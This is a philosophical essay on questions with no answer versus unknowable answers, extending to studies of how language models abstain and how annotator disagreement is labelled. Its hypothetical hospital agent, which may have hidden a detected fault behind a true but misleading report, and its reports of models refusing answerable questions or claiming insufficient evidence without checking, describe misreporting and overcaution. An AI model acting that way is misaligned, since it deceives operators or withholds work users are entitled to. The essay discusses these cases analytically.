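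Asking how an omniscient speaker would behave may not let us avoid theory, because philosophers disagree about what she would do. Paganini (2010), in *God's silence*, considers a line of women whose heights fall in tiny steps from two metres to one. Someone asks an omniscient speaker whether each woman in turn is tall. Williamson argued that all omniscient speakers who were cooperative, and equally cautious where they had a choice, would stop saying "yes" at the same woman, which would reveal a boundary. Hawthorne (2005) defended supervaluationism in *Vagueness and the mind of God*. According to Paganini, he thought the speaker's "yes" would gradually change into something that was definitely not a "yes", with no sharp point where it stopped.

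Paganini disagrees with both. If Annie is definitely a borderline case, a helpful speaker who knows this will say so. But the line must also include someone like Mary, about whom nothing of this kind is definite, not even that she is borderline, or there would be a sharp boundary somewhere between the groups. Anything the speaker said about Mary's height, beyond truisms, would claim more than is settled, so no rule for being helpful covers her. Paganini concludes that we can't use an omniscient speaker to judge theories of vagueness. The full-information test is still good at finding cases of ordinary ignorance, like the purse, but it doesn't settle whether Dorr or an epistemicist is right about Alfred.

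### Determination

Taylor bases his wider account on the idea that indeterminacy involves some kind of underdetermination by more basic facts. This suggests testing whether the answer could differ while all the more basic facts stayed the same. Quine argued similarly about translation, taking physical facts as the basic ones.

Suppose Alfred has a double with exactly the same hairs, in a town where people use "bald" exactly as we do. It would be absurd to say that one is bald and the other isn't. So the answer can't differ while the basic facts stay the same, and the test as I have worded it would wrongly count Alfred's borderline case as settled. A better test is whether the basic facts *favour* one answer over the other. In Alfred's case, they don't seem to.

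The improved test still fails if the fact in question is itself basic. If no deeper fact explains the electron's charge, nothing more basic favours one value over another, but the charge has a value. The same goes for the result of yesterday's quantum coin toss.

### Readings

In *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy* (2008), the philosopher Robert Williams describes sitting on a blue-green chair and asks whether our words, our knowledge or the world itself kept him from saying whether it was blue. The readings test checks whether the words are the cause. We list the admissible interpretations of the words and check whether the answer changes between them. If it does, the question as worded has no settled answer, and we can often replace it with several questions that do. For example, "Was A heavier than B?", in the old sense that did not separate mass from weight, becomes one question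 about mass and another about weight.

A question may have no answer even if making its words more precise wouldn't change how we answer it. "Heads" is already precise enough to ask how tomorrow's coin will land, yet several philosophers think that question has no answer today. Elizabeth Barnes uses this possibility to define vagueness in the world itself as the vagueness that would remain if all our words were precise. Eklund objects that one could define "ambiguity in the world" the same way, as the ambiguity that would remain if we cleared up every ambiguous word, and we would still have no idea what that could be.

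The test also depends on the list of interpretations. An epistemicist thinks only one interpretation of "blue" is correct, so for her the answer never changes.

### A mistake on one side

Wright's *On Being in a Quandary* (2001) contrasts two kinds of disagreement. People arguing about whether snails are delicious might know everything relevant and still disagree, and we may feel that they should just agree to differ. When people disagree about whether the snails eaten in France also live in Scotland, we think someone has got the facts wrong.

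Wright had earlier turned this contrast into a criterion, which he called *cognitive command*. A subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it, unless it comes from vagueness, involves a cognitive shortcoming on at least one side, such as an error or missing information. *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (Wright 1994) defends the criterion against Williamson, who argued that it is trivial because every subject meets it. For example, if one person says that rhubarb is delicious and another says that it is disgusting, they can't both be right, so at least one of them holds an untrue opinion, which seems to be a shortcoming.

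Wright answers that "they are not both right" doesn't imply that either person in particular is wrong, unless we assume there is a fact about rhubarb. He then considers a better version of the objection, in which Ann thinks rhubarb is disgusting and Ben thinks it isn't.

1. Suppose that neither of them has made a mistake.
2. If rhubarb is disgusting, Ben is mistaken. So, by line 1, rhubarb is not disgusting.
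3. But then Ann is mistaken, which contradicts line 1.
4. So it is not the case that neither of them has made a mistake.

In ordinary logic, it follows that one of them has made a mistake. Wright accepts line 4 but, like an intuitionist, rejects this last step. He points out that the same argument applies to a shade on the border between red and purple, where he thinks people may reasonably give either verdict. So he says neither that someone must be wrong nor that nobody is. This is an odd result for anyone who wants to settle such disputes by saying that nobody is wrong. People who keep ordinary logic, like Dorr and the supervaluationists, must accept that either Ann or Ben is mistaken. They can add that neither is *determinately* mistaken, and use that as the test instead.

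The test is harder to apply to the lost coins. Suppose one historian guesses that the purse held eleven coins and another guesses twelve. We could find no flaw in their reasoning, just as we find none in Ann's or Ben's. Wright discusses a similar case, in which two scientists follow good methods and reach conflicting theories. He says that if we think there is a fact that one of them has got wrong, we have to count merely holding an untrue opinion as a shortcoming. But then we need to know that there is a fact before we can apply the test, and we wanted the test to show us that.

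### A possible witness

One test is whether someone in the right place, at the right time, with the right abilities, could have found out. Dummett applied it to statements about the past. Wright has a more general notion, *superassertibility*. A statement is superassertible if some body of information would justify it and it would remain justified however much that information grew or improved.

Williamson objected with a version of Fitch's argument. "The purse held eleven coins and nobody ever has reason to think so" may be true, but nobody could have good reason to believe all of it. Wright replies, adapting an idea of Dorothy Edgington's, that "nobody" covers a particular group of people. Someone outside the group could have good reason to believe that there were eleven coins and that nobody in the group ever had reason to think so. She couldn't use the word "nobody" to say this, because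 it would then include her. Wright compares this to a row of blindfolded children who can't move. The leftmost child has no reason to say "I am the leftmost", but someone watching has good reason to make the same claim by saying "She is the leftmost."

Wright also says that superassertibility was never meant to stand in for truth in subjects where truth may go beyond all possible evidence. So the impossibility of a witness shows that there is no answer only if every truth of that kind is knowable.

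### Six questions

The table shows the result of each test for six questions from earlier sections. "Answer" means the test suggests that the question has a right answer, and "No answer" means it suggests that there isn't one.

| Question | Full information | Determination | Readings | Mistake | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many coins were in the purse? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Unclear | Answer |
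| What is a Busy Beaver number that no human can establish? | Answer, if the reasoner has no limits | Answer | Answer, if "finite" is definite | Answer | No answer |
| Is the continuum hypothesis true? | Depends on the list of facts | Depends on the list of facts | No answer, if "set" has several admissible readings | No answer | No answer |
| Will tomorrow's quantum coin land heads? (asked today) | Depends on whether the list covers tomorrow | No answer | Answer | Unclear | Answer, after a wait |
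| Is Alfred, a borderline case, bald? | No answer | No answer | No answer | Does not apply | No answer |
| Does "gavagai" mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part"? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The Busy Beaver row contains one clear failure. No human witness could establish the number, but the rules of the machines seem to determine it. An unlimited reasoner could do better, because Chalmers allows her infinitely long proofs, which could confirm that a machine never halts. We could also rule out at least one of any two proposed values with a finite calculation, even if nobody could ever confirm the right one. Suppose Ann says BB(n) is k, and Ben says it is a larger number m. We could run every n-state machine for m steps. If one halts at exactly step m, Ann is wrong, because that machine took more than k steps. If none does, Ben is wrong.

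We know of no such calculation for the continuum hypothesis. Its results on the full-information and determination tests depend on the list of basic facts. Both tests give an answer if the list includes facts about sets, but probably don't if it includes only facts about physics, experience and language. So these results only reflect the view of sets that we started with. The "No answer" under "Mistake" comes from disputes in which neither side seems at fault, and, as Clarke-Doane argued, there have been similar disputes about ordinary axioms.

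For tomorrow's coin toss, the determination test gives "No answer" because the facts up to today favour neither outcome, while the witness test gives "Answer" because anyone can wait and look. These results don't conflict, because the first concerns whether anything settles the matter yet and the second whether we will be able to find out. Ockham and Thomason could accept both results and still disagree about whether "heads" is true today.

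The last two rows look the most secure because the tests agree, but the results are not independent. For Alfred, they all rely on the claim that hairs and usage don't fix a limit for "bald". An epistemicist rejects that claim, and so would change almost the whole row. Likewise, a critic who thinks the speaker's brain favours "rabbit" would change the last row. So instead of counting how many tests point each way, we should ask what each result depends on and whether we have separate reasons to believe it.

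### No proof, no evidence, no agreement

The lack of a proof doesn't mean that a question has no answer, though people often infer this. The Busy Beaver numbers and the Rosser sentence are counterexamples. A proof doesn't guarantee an answer either, because it depends on the axioms. For example, the continuum hypothesis can be proved from some proposed axioms, and its negation from others.

A lack of evidence doesn't show which kind of question one has either. The evidence about the shopkeeper's purse is gone, but that doesn't show whether there is a fact about the number of coins. With Alfred we have all the evidence we could want and still can't answer. People hesitate in both situations, so their hesitation doesn't distinguish them. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, notes that speakers faced with a borderline case may hesitate despite having all the relevant information,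 disagree with no hope of settling it, or agree that any clear verdict would be wrong. Most people take this behaviour as a sign that there is no fact, while epistemicists take it as a sign that nobody knows where the limit is.

People can also keep disagreeing about a question that has a factual answer. One of Wright's examples is whether infant mortality was much higher in Victorian times than in Roman times. Historians might never agree, because few Roman records survive, but nobody would call the answer a matter of taste. Agreement doesn't show that there is a fact either. If everybody alive enjoyed snails, that wouldn't make it a fact that snails are delicious in the same sense that it is a fact where snails live.

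Wright uses "rampant realism" for the view that there is a hidden fact about whether snails are delicious, so one side of any dispute about them is wrong in a way that nobody can detect. He thinks this view may be harder to defend than the epistemic view of vagueness. Anyone who understands "red" must call certain shades red, and an epistemicist can use those shades to help explain which property the word stands for. But people don't have to call any particular taste delicious to show that they understand the word, so it is unclear what could connect "delicious" to one hidden property instead of another.

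### Is "no fact of the matter" a way out?

According to Jason Turner, Chalmers suggests three responses when it seems that an ideal reasoner could not work out the answer to a hard question. We can insist that she could, add facts to the list she reasons from, or say that the answer is indeterminate, so she has nothing to work out. Turner uses a dispute about whether composite objects exist to argue that calling the answer indeterminate has consequences we may not want.

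*Compositional nihilists* believe that the only material objects are things without parts, which philosophers call atoms. On their view, there are atoms arranged in the shape of a table, but there is no table. Their opponents say that the table exists too. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that there is no fact about who is right, because each side can describe the same arrangement of atoms without leaving anything out.

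But the world may not consist of atoms. Perhaps everything has parts, and those parts have parts, and so on without end. Philosophers call such stuff *gunk*. It seems impossible to describe gunk fully without mentioning wholes, because there are no smallest pieces to describe instead. Turner's argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. If nihilism is true, gunk is impossible, and if nihilism is false, gunk is possible. So if it is indeterminate whether nihilism is true, it is indeterminate whether gunk is possible.
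2. If there is gunk, it is determinate that there is, because nobody could describe it equally well without wholes.
3. Whatever exists is possible. So if there is gunk, it is determinate that gunk is possible.
4. So if there is gunk, it is not indeterminate whether nihilism is true.
5. Someone who says that it is indeterminate claims to know this just by thinking about the dispute.
6. So she can work out, just by thinking, that there is no gunk.

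Line 6 is hard to accept. Physicists might one day find reasons to believe in gunk, and it would be strange if we could rule it out merely because philosophers were stuck.

She could reply that there is no fact about nihilism only if everything consists of atoms. Then she would have to find out whether it does before dismissing the dispute. Turner thinks this reply would be out of character, since she denied there was a fact because of the nature of the dispute, which would be the same in a world of gunk.

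Someone who says there is no fact of the matter also can't stay neutral between the two sides. Some opponents of nihilism argue that gunk might exist, that it is therefore possible, and that nihilism is therefore false. Nihilists reject one of these steps. Anyone who says there is no fact of the matter must also reject one and explain why. Turner concludes that "it is indeterminate" is one more contested position in the dispute, and may be no easier to establish than nihilism itself.

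So we need positive reasons to call a question indeterminate, and being stuck on it isn't one. The case for saying this about "heavier than" was good because it rested on evidence about how people used the phrase.

### Splitting a mixed question

Many practical questions combine several kinds of difficulty. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to update its booking software overnight. In the morning the agent reports "No problems found". A week later the staff discover a fault, but a disk failure has destroyed the logs from that night. Did the agent deceive its operators?

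Part of this question is about lost facts, such as whether the agent ran all its checks and whether any of them detected the fault before the agent wrote the report. These questions have answers, because anyone reading the logs that night could have found out. Whether the answers are now unknowable depends on which records survive. The operators should look for copies of the logs and for records on other machines that the agent used. They could also rerun the same model on the same task. If the model conceals the fault in 15 runs out of 100, that is some evidence about the lost run, but it doesn't establish what happened.

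Another part of the question concerns the word "deceive". Suppose the agent skipped one check and reported that it had found no problems. The report was true, but it would lead most readers to believe that the agent had checked everything. Some people would call this deception and others careless reporting, and the way we use the word doesn't seem to favour either. The readings test suits this part of the question. The operators can say exactly what they want to know, for example whether the agent left out anything that its instructions told it to report. That is a different question, and it is easier to answer.

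Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the language for describing them. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and the dispute is over whether he goes round the squirrel. To test whether a dispute is verbal, we can ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. If the operators ban "deceive", they may still disagree about what the agent knew and what it was trying to do.

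The interpretive part is whether the agent understood that there was a fault and wrote the report to hide it, or misread the result of a check. Under the determination test, this question has an answer if anything in the network, or in what the agent did that night or would do in similar situations, favours one of these descriptions. The operators may still have lost the evidence for that answer. If nothing favours either description, there is no fact about what the agent was trying to do. The operators may be unable to tell whether the question has an answer, because the logs would have been their best evidence for that too.

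Once they have separated the parts, the operators can say what they don't know. Suppose they think there are only three possibilities for the lost run:

- The agent ran every check and none of them detected the fault, so it did not deceive anyone. They give this a credence of 0.5.
- A check detected the fault, and the agent planned to hide it, so it did deceive them. They give this 0.2.
- The agent skipped a check and wrote the misleading but true report, and nothing settles whether this was deception. They give this 0.3.

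On Field's proposal, their credence that the agent deceived them should be 0.2 and their credence that it didn't should be 0.5. The 0.3 for the last case goes to neither. An epistemicist who thought a hidden "yes" and a hidden "no" equally likely in the last case would split the 0.3 equally and end up with 0.35 and 0.65.

If somebody then finds a copy of the logs, the operators will learn which of the three cases is real. In the first two, that answers their question. In the third, they are no longer ignorant about the run, and on Field's proposal both of their credences fall to 0.

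## Do current language models tell the two kinds apart?

The hospital's operators had to work out for themselves which parts of their question had answers. We might hope a language model could do this for them. To test this, we could ask a model how many coins the shopkeeper had, then tell it exactly how many hairs Alfred has and ask whether he is bald. A model that told the two kinds of question apart would reply that the shopkeeper had a definite number of coins, which nobody can now find out, and that Alfred is a borderline case. We would need less famous examples, because the model's training data probably includes what philosophers say about bald men.

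Researchers have mostly tested whether a model withholds an answer when it should, which is simpler than telling the two kinds apart. What their results show about that distinction depends on which questions they grouped together.

### One score for several kinds of doubt

Most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty produce a single number. It may come from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, from comparing its answers when the same question is repeated, or from the model's own stated confidence. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 such scores on three matched sets of 539 questions.

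Each question in the first set has one right answer, which annotators confirmed by searching the web, so a model that gets it wrong lacks the knowledge. Each question in the second set has more than one right answer, as with "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The researchers made the third set by removing a detail from each question in the first, so that nobody could answer without asking what the questioner meant.

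They ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To grade a score, they discarded the answers it marked as least certain and checked how much better the remaining answers were. A grade of 1 means the score ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives the grades of four scores, averaged over the five models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with ambiguous questions mixed in | All three sets |
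|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Semantic density, which combines the two | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 scores did worse once something other than missing knowledge could make a model unsure. Questions with several right answers made models look too uncertain. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal might give camel, scorpion, lizard and fox a probability of 25 per cent each. All four are right, but a model choosing between four dates for a battle could give the same probabilities, and at least three of the dates would be wrong. Ambiguous questions made models look too certain, because the models tended to settle on one interpretation.

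None of these 1,617 questions lacks an answer in the way that "Is Alfred bald?" may. The questions in the first two sets have right answers that people know, and the questioner can supply the detail missing from those in the third. But a single score would have the same trouble with the harder cases. If a model is evenly split between "yes" and "no", its score will be the same whether the question is "Is the glass at least 65 per cent full?" or "Is it pretty full?". On Field's proposal, a person who is sure that the glass is borderline should have a credence of 0 in both answers to the second question, and a single score can't show how this differs from uncertainty about the first.

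### Noticing ambiguity and saying so

A model may also detect something about a question without mentioning it in its reply. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked whether each question was ambiguous. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?", which doesn't give a year. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, all of which had been out for more than a year.

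When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models were right about 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But they did worse on the clear ones, so part of this success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 called too few ambiguous, and recognised only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 per cent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones, but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. A model could learn from the passages who was president in each year, but not which year the user had in mind.

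Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguous questions by what was missing or unclear, such as a date, a place or which of several people with the same name the user meant. The user could clear up any of these, so their experiment doesn't concern questions without answers. But it is relevant to testing the harder distinction between unknowable answers and questions with no answer. A model that replies "I don't know" about both the coins and Alfred might still classify the two questions correctly if asked, so a researcher would have to test both its replies and its classifications.

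Whether a model should ask for clarification may also depend on what it has learned. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. They call the number of right answers to a question its *world ambiguity*, and the number of those that a given model can produce its *model ambiguity*. A model that has learned about only one of the films can produce only one answer, though the question still has two.

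To estimate which answers a model has available, they ask it to list every plausible answer. For each one, they have it write a more specific question that the answer would fit, and then answer that question several times. They keep the answer if the model reliably returns to it. This method found the set of available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons, which covered four models and three datasets. The researchers then propose a rule for how the model should respond:

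- If it has no valid answer available, it should abstain.
- If it has exactly one, it should give it.
- If it has several, it should ask the user which interpretation she meant.

The rule can lead a model to give users the wrong answer, a problem Tang and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model may know that there are two films but know who did the voice in only one of them. Because it has only one answer available, the rule requires it to answer without mentioning the other film, and a user who meant that film will get the wrong name.

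The rule also doesn't separate our two kinds. A model that never learned the capital of Chad has no answer available, and neither does any model asked about the shopkeeper's coins, so both should abstain, although only the second should add that nobody can find out. Questions without answers don't fit the framework, because Tang and colleagues define the right answers by a probability distribution. Since probabilities add up to 1, every question has at least one right answer. For Alfred, we could at best count both "yes" and "no" as right, since each is correct on some admissible interpretation of "bald". Under the rule, the model should then ask which interpretation the user meant, but she probably had no exact number of hairs in mind.

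### What counts as "unanswerable"

For several years, researchers have been collecting questions that models shouldn't answer. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from 2023, included a task called Known Unknowns, with questions about future events and unsolved problems. Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues built a larger dataset, Known Unknown Questions, and divided it into types. In 2024 Faeze Brahman and colleagues published CoCoNot, a set of about a thousand prompts, mostly written by a language model, that a model should not simply comply with. The reasons include safety, false assumptions, subjective questions, unknown answers and gibberish.

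Kirichenko and colleagues included parts of all three in AbstentionBench. They kept five of the types in Known Unknown Questions, and these match the distinctions in this subject more closely than most. I wrote the examples in the table rather than taking them from the dataset.

| Type | Example | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problem | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | Yes, if "finite" is definite |
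| Future unknown | Who will win the men's football World Cup in 2038? | Philosophers disagree about whether there is one yet |
| Controversial | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Philosophers disagree |
| Ambiguous | Who was the president in 1990? | Yes, once the asker names a country |
| False premise | How old is the present King of France? | No, because France has no king |

AbstentionBench's scoring doesn't reflect these distinctions, because the labels record only whether a model should abstain. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply counts as abstaining, and it agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time. Saying "I don't know", adding caveats and pointing out that the question can't be answered all count as abstaining. So a model that said "nobody knows" about Alfred and "there's no fact of the matter" about the shopkeeper's coins would get full marks for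 both.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the leading ones struggled with every kind of question except those with unknown answers. These models were almost perfect on BIG-Bench's Known Unknowns, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. So in 2025 models did best in the category that mixes the two kinds, but their success shows only that they abstained, not that they could tell the two kinds apart.

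A benchmark's labels can also unintentionally assume that moral questions have no objective answers. AbstentionBench includes MoralChoice, a dataset of moral dilemmas, and labels those with no generally accepted choice as ones where the model should abstain. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could accept that label, since she might think the answer exists but is hard to know. But the benchmark also has a "subjective" category, for questions whose correct answer depends on personal viewpoint. Putting the question about eating meat there would assume that she is wrong. Lack of agreement doesn't show that the answer depends on viewpoint, just as it didn't for Victorian and Roman infant mortality.

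A benchmark can instead try to leave out questions that have no answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ* from about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people answer each other's questions. They kept only questions that were at least two years old and had attracted many readers and votes. A language model then checked whether each question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

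These questions are hard, but most of them should have answers, so "unsolved" here mostly means unknown rather than unknowable. Many ask for a mathematical proof, and others ask for the title of a science-fiction book from a half-remembered plot, which the book's author would recognize at once. Some of the mathematical questions might be independent of the standard axioms, even if a language model judged them solvable.

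Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they screened the answers with a chain of model checks, and the best model passed on only 15 per cent of questions. People then checked answers to 91 of the 144 questions on which some model had passed, and accepted answers to 10. Many of the rejected answers cited a publication that didn't exist. The models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably solve more. Checks on questions that really have no answer would also have to work without an answer key, so they might let through wrong answers too.

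Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, counting abstention as correct when a question has an ordinary answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version includes the right answer among the options, and the other replaces it with a wrong one, so the only correct response is to abstain, even though a published paper answers the question. This is a sensible test of whether a model will pick a wrong option just because it is there. But pooling these items with the dilemmas from MoralChoice would produce a set of "unanswerable" questions with almost nothing in common.

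### When a model says "I don't know"

The models in AbstentionBench answered too often. Some 2026 models often decline to answer, at least when the instructions let them. *FinCutBench* (2026) reports a test of five recent models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance, covering January to September 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of the four options, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it could say "I don't know", it did so 96.4 per cent of the time. It was right in 98.4 per cent of the few answers it gave, but these correct answers made up only 3.5 per cent of all its responses. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra said "I don't know" only 63.7 per cent of the time, and about half of its answers were right.

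All of these questions have recorded answers. Astra's "I don't know" was honest in that it usually wasn't sure, but it also gave that reply to many questions on which it had a fairly good idea. A user who got the same reply to a question about the shopkeeper's coins couldn't tell whether to look the answer up or give up.

*EarthRecord* (2026) shows that a model may also call the evidence insufficient before examining it. Models answer questions about changes in the land by using tools to examine satellite images. For 12 of the questions, the right answer is "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of their 36 attempts at those questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

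But three of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, also answered "insufficient evidence" in 30 to 43 per cent of attempts at answerable questions that ask them to recognise something, usually without opening an image. They declined 19, 25 and 28 of these questions respectively in all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 6, 12 and 15 of the same questions correctly every time. When the three models answered questions that needed a map, they were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time, which was better than less cautious models. So their caution avoided some errors, but "insufficient evidence" often meant only that two or three steps had not been enough. We need to know which methods a model has tried before we can conclude anything from its failure.

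How often a model abstains can depend more on the wording of its instructions than on its uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models given a scoring rule that states how sure they should be before answering, such as 75 per cent. Adding a line that told the models how to abstain and restricted the format of their replies raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point, although a model following the rule should have abstained more. The rate was already 93 per cent at the lower threshold, which left little room for an increase, but without the added line a higher threshold didn't make the models more cautious either. We therefore can't infer much about what a model takes to be unknowable from how often it says "I don't know".

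A model could also give a less precise answer instead of guessing or abstaining. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of Albert Einstein's date of birth. If a model's attempts disagree about the day and month but all say 1879, it should answer 1879. They trained four open models to do this, and all four became more accurate on dates and, with wrong answers counted against them, gave more useful information. Dorr's respondent, who knows the water level is between 60 and 70 per cent, should treat the level the same way. This works because there is an exact level within that range. The question of whether it is "pretty full" has no such exact answer, unless the epistemicist is right.

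### Signals inside the network

The numbers inside a network may show how a model classifies a question even when its words don't. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the network produces as it processes a sentence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to say when a problem is unsolvable.

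*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates two reasons a model might hold back: it would get the answer wrong, or the question itself is faulty. In models from three families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), confidence in an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was right, but not to whether the question was faulty. A probe recovered much of the information about faulty questions. On questions with false presuppositions that people had actually asked, classifiers that used only the model's outputs scored 0.50 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. This is the clearest evidence that a model can carry separate signs of "I don't know this" and "something is wrong with this question". But anyone can find out what is wrong with a question about the King of France by looking up the history, and the result doesn't show whether borderline cases would produce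 the same sign.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They objected to earlier probes that allowed only two answers and assumed that a model's support for a statement and for its denial must add up to 1. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its denial strongly enough, and neither otherwise.

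This resembles Field's proposal about credences, but it puts both kinds of question in the same class. Suppose that "strong enough" means 80 per cent. "The number of coins was odd" and its denial each have a credence of 50 per cent, while "Joe is rich" and its denial each have a credence of 0 on Field's proposal. None of these reaches 80 per cent, so both statements count as neither. Even if a model had the right credences, which differ between the two cases, the classification would not distinguish them.

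Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For the "neither" class, they made up names that occur nowhere else, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes with only the classes "true" and "false" often confidently put such statements into one of them. A new probe with all three classes did better, including on subjects other than the one it had trained on. They conclude that the models have a third signal that differs from both truth and falsehood.

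The researchers used invented names to stand for things a model has never learned, which is reasonable because nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly what the models have read. But for a person who knows there is no such city, the sentence about Staakess has a false presupposition, like "The King of France is bald". The third signal may also respond to something simpler, such as unfamiliar names. The researchers checked that the direction they found for "true" affects what a model writes, by pushing the network's numbers along it and measuring the change in the probabilities of the right words. They didn't report the same check for "neither".

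Apart from the invented statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only statements with a clear, checkable truth value, to be sure what their probe was measuring. They suggest that later work could take its "neither" statements from events after a model's training or from texts that reflect human uncertainty. Events after training have answers that weren't in the training data, while some of the cases that people are unsure about may have no answer. Researchers could test whether a probe can tell these two groups apart by labelling them separately and matching them for length, subject and familiar names.

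## What goes wrong when a question without an answer is graded as if it had one?

Few datasets have a separate label for questions without an answer. Usually each item gets one recorded answer, and developers settle disagreements by vote. Suppose a system is learning to judge height from photographs, and one shows Tom, who at 181 cm is a borderline case of a tall man.

1. Five people look at the photograph and answer "tall" or "not tall", because the form allows nothing else.
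2. Neither Tom's height nor the meaning of "tall" settles the matter, so their answers depend on their habits, such as whom they usually stand next to.
3. The developers record the majority answer, say "tall", as correct.
4. The system gets credit for matching the recorded answers, so in cases like Tom's it learns to predict what such people would say.
5. A user asks about Tom, and the system calls him tall in the same way that it would call a man of 190 cm tall.

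The user thinks she has learned something about Tom, but she has learned something about five strangers.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, examined 9,553 Instagram comments that panels of five had rated for cyberbullying. Most of the panel had counted each comment as bullying, and one level of severity (mild, moderate or severe) had received the most votes. All five people chose the same level for only 4.1 per cent of the comments. The vote was three to two for another 28.6 per cent, and no level got more than two votes for 20.4 per cent. A dataset that keeps only the winning level records these split votes exactly like the unanimous ones.

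Disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that the questions have no answer, since people also disagree about infant mortality in Roman times. But treating every minority vote as a mistake assumes that the questions do have one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) compares two ways of counting annotators' errors. Ambiguous items were about nine times as likely as others to count as mislabelled when answers were compared with a shared consensus label. They had fewer errors than other items when annotators later assessed their own answers. The ninefold difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of answers. The second result is more informative, since annotators whose answers had been counted as mistakes mostly didn't see them as mistakes when they looked again.

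### Why a bigger panel does not help

The natural response to a split vote is to ask more people. Suppose 55 per cent of people would call Tom tall. In a panel of five, the chance of exactly three "yes" votes is about 0.337, of four 0.206 and of five 0.050, so a majority votes "yes" about 59 per cent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other panels, and for a town where only 45 per cent would call him tall.

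| Panel size | Chance of "yes" if 55% would say yes | Chance of "yes" if 45% would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 1,001 people, Tom is as borderline as before, but the label hardly ever changes when the developers repeat the exercise, so it looks like a solid measurement. The panel has reliably measured which side of 50 per cent the town is on, and a panel in the other town would return the opposite label just as reliably.

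The same arithmetic helps when a question has an answer and each voter is more likely than not to find it, as with the hundred lines of scribes copying the shopkeeper's record. A larger vote is then more likely to be right. We can't tell from the vote totals whether those conditions hold, because a vote of 56 to 45 can occur either way.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another response is to train on the whole spread of answers. Suppose that 62 people in 100 think one sentence follows from another, 25 think it neither follows nor conflicts, and 13 think it conflicts. Training on the majority label teaches the model to treat "follows" as certain, whereas a *soft label* assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13.

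In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on sentence pairs like this, on the politeness of messages, and on pictures that people find hard to classify. Soft labels reduced the distance between the models' predictions and the spread of annotators' answers by 32 per cent on average. Accuracy against the majority answer rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the sentence pairs and stayed about the same on the other two tasks.

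Training on soft labels, which record how people's answers were split, can teach a model which items people disagree about, rather than just making it more hesitant about everything. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with answers from 100 people. The correlation between a model's uncertainty about an item and people's disagreement about it was 0.643 with soft labels and 0.487 with majority labels. Moving a fixed share of every majority label from the winning answer to the others, at five different strengths, never raised the correlation above 0.489.

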